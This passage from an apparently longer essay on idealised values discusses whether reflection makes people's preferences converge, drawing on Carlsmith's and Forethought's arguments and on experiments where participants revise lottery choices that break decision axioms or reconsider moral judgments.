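| | Value by the ambitious worldview | Value by the contemplative worldview |
|---|---|---|
| The life she would lead if ambitious | 3 | 2 |
| The life she would lead if contemplative | 1 | 8 |

Let λ be the weight she gives to the worldview she would have after the change. Staying ambitious is worth 3 to her, and changing is worth

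(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × 8 = 1 + 7λ.

She changes if her flexibility, λ, is more than 2/7. If she were already contemplative, she would stay that way however flexible she was, because staying would be worth 8 and changing back at most 3. Flexible people therefore all end up contemplative, while inflexible people keep the outlook they started with.

In this example, people converge on the contemplative outlook because the life it leads to scores highly by that outlook's own standards, which is a questionable reason for adopting it. A life would score even higher under an outlook on which every life is wonderful. The comparison also needs a common scale for the two worldviews, as averaging Karim's two utility functions did.

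### Agreement between different people

Smith once expected all fully rational agents to want the same things, but later gave up most of that claim. Freivogel's results suggest he was right to, since pairs of people reached the same equilibrium much less often than individuals each reached a single one. Whether this disagreement matters depends on what people then do with their values.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith starts from the common worry that a very powerful AI with values slightly different from ours could create a future we would consider almost worthless. He points out that this reasoning doesn't depend on the system being artificial. If two people's values differed slightly after reflection, and one of them had the power to reshape the world, the other might also consider the result almost worthless.

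Suppose two sisters both give money to a children's hospital. After long reflection, one cares only about pleasure, while the other cares about pleasure and friendship. Both would still support the hospital. But if the first sister could rebuild the world as she liked, she might fill it with simple creatures that feel intense pleasure and never meet, and the second would think something essential was missing. Carlsmith's conclusion is conditional because nobody knows how far people's values would differ after reflection.

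*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, expresses doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them. It also argues against relying on present agreement. People with very different ultimate aims all want health, safety and money, because these are useful for almost anything. That agreement could disappear once technology lets everyone pursue their ultimate aims directly.

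It presents bargaining as more promising. Suppose the first sister wants as much pleasure as possible, anywhere, and the second mainly wants one beautiful planet where people live among friends. They could divide a galaxy so that both got nearly everything they wanted. If each wanted every planet used in her own way, a bargain would get each of them only a share of the planets. Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats, and someone who threatened to create what others most hate could leave everyone worse off.

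People may also need to agree on much less than their whole outlook. Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral doctrines could each find good reasons, from their own point of view, to accept the same principles of justice. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, uses Beisbart and colleagues' model to study when that could happen.

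## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

When Savage saw that his Allais choices broke his own axiom, he changed one of them and regarded the change as a correction. Since the 1960s, researchers have looked for other people whose choices break an axiom, pointed out the conflict, and recorded what they do. If most people responded as Savage did, that would support the claim that reflection makes preferences coherent.

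### Arguments on both sides

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) gave business executives choices designed to make them break the axioms. He then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. The results suggested that people want to correct violations of transitivity once someone points them out. But the executives might have changed their answers just to avoid looking foolish in front of an expert.

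In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a fairer test. They gave 29 people choices like Allais's, then had each person read an argument against the choice they had made, whether it broke Savage's axiom or kept it. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two recent, much larger studies that support the result.

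One of these studies paid 147 students in Osnabrück according to their choices between lotteries like Allais's.

| First choices | Argument the student then read | Students | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the axiom | For breaking it | 87 | 33 (38%) |
| Broke the axiom | For keeping it | 60 | 32 (53%) |

Sixty students broke the axiom before reading the arguments and 61 broke it afterwards, although 65 had switched between obeying and breaking it. The later violations were also more systematic, with 50 of the 61 fitting Allais's pattern.

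About half of the students who read Savage's argument for his axiom accepted it, which is some evidence that people correct choices that break the axiom when they reflect on them. But the argument for breaking the axiom also persuaded many students, so this kind of reflection didn't make the group more coherent. The end point of reflection may also not be unique, because an adviser who presented only one of the arguments could have moved the group in that direction.

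### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people's own principles do the arguing. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They saw six axioms as simple diagrams, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each axiom, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves.
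2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers took many of these from earlier experiments in which people had broken the axioms.
3. Whenever their choices broke an axiom they had selected, they saw the axiom and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, withdraw the axiom, do both, or leave the conflict as it was.

On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom, but those who did were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't selected it, a difference that may be due to chance.

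The last stage produced 468 conflicts. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of them, withdrew the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%. When they settled a conflict by revising their choices or withdrawing the axiom, they kept the axiom almost four times out of five. They may have left some conflicts alone because they were tired. In a version that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, participants left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

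People might also have followed any rule an experimenter showed them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, tells someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose C over A. On average, only 11% of participants selected each opposite rule. But when their choices broke one they had selected, they changed the choices to obey it 20% of the time. This rate gives a rough idea of how many revisions come from a general willingness to follow rules.

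The comparison looks very different from one axiom to another:

| Axiom | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice each time. | 79% of 52 conflicts | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B. | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, changing that part in both makes no difference. | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
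| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Stochastic dominance: choose the lottery with better chances at every level of prize. | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

When people revised their choices, they clearly preferred transitivity to its opposite, but the evidence that they preferred independence to its opposite is much weaker. In a second experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence alone with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

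This matters because someone who corrects every violation of transitivity but keeps her violations of independence may end up like Nora, with an orderly ranking of lotteries that expected utility can't represent.

The online experiment also tested careful thinking, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 17% withdrew the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% withdrew the axiom. This is the opposite of what we would expect if careful thought led people to accept independence. The evidence is weak, though, because the test measures a habit of mind rather than the effect of reflection.

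### Checking the result

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, correcting for the extra weight that had gone to people who broke many axioms and to axioms with many test questions. Only transitivity and the rule about irrelevant alternatives still prompted clearly more revisions than their opposites. For some of the other axioms, there is too little data to show much either way. The comparison for consistency, for instance, includes only seven conflicts with the opposite rule.

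They then repeated the experiment online with 451 Americans, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically significant, but in the original laboratory experiment people corrected about 71% of their violations of the selected rule. The online experiment used partly different lotteries, and online participants tend to pay less attention. About half of them (51%) selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many hadn't understood it.

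Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom than as mistakes. They also suggest that people may have trouble seeing how a rule about mixtures of lotteries applies to their choices. The difference matters for idealised values because someone who understands independence and rejects it is unlikely to adopt it after further reflection, whereas someone who never understood it might.

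### Seeing a reason to break the rule

A diagram of an axiom can make it look obviously right without showing why anyone would want to break it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to address this. They left out the opposite rules, which may have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They also showed participants what each lottery would have paid if they had picked the other one:

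| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so stochastic dominance favours Lottery 1. But anyone who takes Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret may prefer Lottery 2.

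Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn. Far fewer participants than in Ohio wanted choices made for them according to the axioms: 83% for stochastic dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. Everyone then reviewed all their relevant choices, including those that violated no axiom.

The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 cases (237 people with four axioms each) fell into one of these groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations for stochastic dominance, but clearly less common for the other three axioms, including transitivity.

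This seems to contradict the Ohio results, but the two experiments counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also included everyone who had never wanted the axiom, which for branch independence was most participants.

"Intentional" may also be too strong. Declining a choice assistant only means preferring to choose for oneself, and a person can prefer that while thinking transitivity is a sensible principle. Choosing Lottery 2 can also be coherent, if getting nothing when one could have had €30 counts as a worse outcome than simply getting nothing. These experiments describe outcomes only as sums of money, so they can't distinguish people who reject an axiom from people who care about something the description leaves out.

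### Reconsidering without a rule

Researchers can also reduce the pressure by never mentioning an axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They presented the same decisions in different ways, explained where a student's answers conflicted, and let the student reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms they tested.

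Other researchers have told participants even less, only repeating the same lotteries or inviting people to revise their answers. According to Herweg and colleagues, choices in these studies generally move towards expected utility. So people become somewhat more coherent even when no one urges them to follow a particular rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that when researchers say so little, someone may revise a choice without knowing what was wrong with it. The researchers can then see that her second answer differs from the first, but not that she thinks it is better, so the revision is weaker evidence that the second answer should take precedence. If she sees both her principle and her choice and then changes the choice, she has at least some reason of her own to prefer the new one.

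### Moral judgments

Experiments on moral judgment give less reason to expect a single end point. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared 324 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 753 other academics and 1,389 people from outside academia. They varied the order in which participants judged pairs of moral cases. One pair consisted of two trolley cases, diverting the trolley and pushing a man in front of it. People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to judge both alike.

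The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. If the order has already influenced people's judgments, making their principles fit those judgments will preserve the influence.

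In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, were just as susceptible. So a person's report that she has settled her view is poor evidence that she has reached the end point of reflection.

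But a brief pause is a very weak form of reflection. The studies also didn't show the philosophers how the order had affected their answers and then ask them to reconsider. Most of them would presumably agree that the order shouldn't matter, and some might have corrected for it.

Longer discussion can change moral views. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article about charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the second.

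Campus receipts suggested that the students were not just telling their teachers what they wanted to hear. The share of the first group's purchases of about $5 or more that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while the second group's share stayed at 52%. In a follow-up with 730 students, half also watched a film with footage from factory farms, which made no detectable difference to their opinions or purchases. Velleman's worry that vivid images could change the result of reflection may therefore matter less in this case, at least once people have read and discussed an argument.

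These experiments show that people sometimes act on a view they reach through argument, so they give it some authority in practice. They don't show that the view deserves that authority, or what view the students would have reached after reading an equally good article for the other side.

### What short experiments leave out

Most of the reflection in the lottery experiments lasted seconds or minutes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people who brought their choices into line with independence took an average of 28 seconds to make their first click, and people who withdrew the axiom took 41. That is too little time to think through an attitude to risk. The stakes were also low, with average earnings of about $14 in Ohio and €26 in Bonn. People might think harder about a real pension, but they might also hold more firmly to a choice that made them feel safe.

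The experiments barely test two of the four axioms, completeness and continuity. Participants had to pick one of the lotteries on offer, so a preferential gap like Leila's would have looked like a preference. The researchers didn't test continuity, and with prizes of $30 or €60 few people would have had a reason to violate it.

Repairing one conflict is also much easier than making all of one's preferences coherent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had an average of six opportunities to revise and dealt with each one separately, but resolving one conflict can create another. Rosa prefers Wales to Sicily, Sicily to Iceland, and Iceland to Wales. Suppose she also prefers Iceland to Norway and Norway to Wales. She could break her original circle by deciding that she prefers Wales to Iceland. But that would create a new circle, in which she prefers Wales to Iceland, Iceland to Norway, and Norway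 to Wales.

With only a few holidays to compare, she would soon notice and try again. But a person's values cover far more options, and many of her moral judgments conflict in ways that are harder to repair. Anna's three judgments about populations, for example, all still seem right to her even after she has seen that they conflict.

### A longer experiment

A more informative experiment would give people months to reflect and then test whether they reached the same conclusions. Researchers could ask 1,000 people about lotteries, careers and moral cases, allowing "no preference" as an answer to each question. To distinguish indifference from a gap in someone's preferences, they would then slightly improve one option and ask again.

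Over the next six months, everyone would read and discuss the same twenty arguments, equally strong on each side, but two randomly chosen groups would receive them in opposite orders. Participants could return to any argument and change any answer. The researchers would point out conflicts without recommending how to resolve them, and would include some appealing but faulty arguments to see whether people were accepting whatever they read.

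Suppose 55% of one group and 40% of the other accepted the repugnant conclusion at the end of the experiment. Apart from sampling error, the order must then have determined the answers of at least 15% of people. With 500 people in each group, the experiment would have about a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40%.

Order could affect individuals even if the percentages were equal, because some people might have moved one way and others the opposite way. In Osnabrück, the total number of violations hardly changed even though almost half of the students switched sides. The researchers could look for such offsetting changes by checking whether order had different effects on people who began with different views, but they couldn't test the same person in both orders without the first influencing the second.

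The next step would be to show each person how people who began with similar views had answered after the other order, along with their reasons, and then allow another month to reconsider. If the two groups' answers converged, the order would seem only to have delayed their agreement. If the answers still differed a year later, that would be direct evidence that reflection has more than one end point for some people. Repeating all the questions after that year would also show how many people had stopped changing their minds, and whether their answers as a whole satisfied the axioms.

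To learn about authority, the researchers could also recruit new people who had not yet reflected, tell each one what people with similar starting views had concluded, and ask whether she would want someone to act on those conclusions on her behalf. Some might accept a conclusion at once, as the woman with the pills would accept her correction. Others might want to hear the arguments first, or refuse regardless of the arguments.
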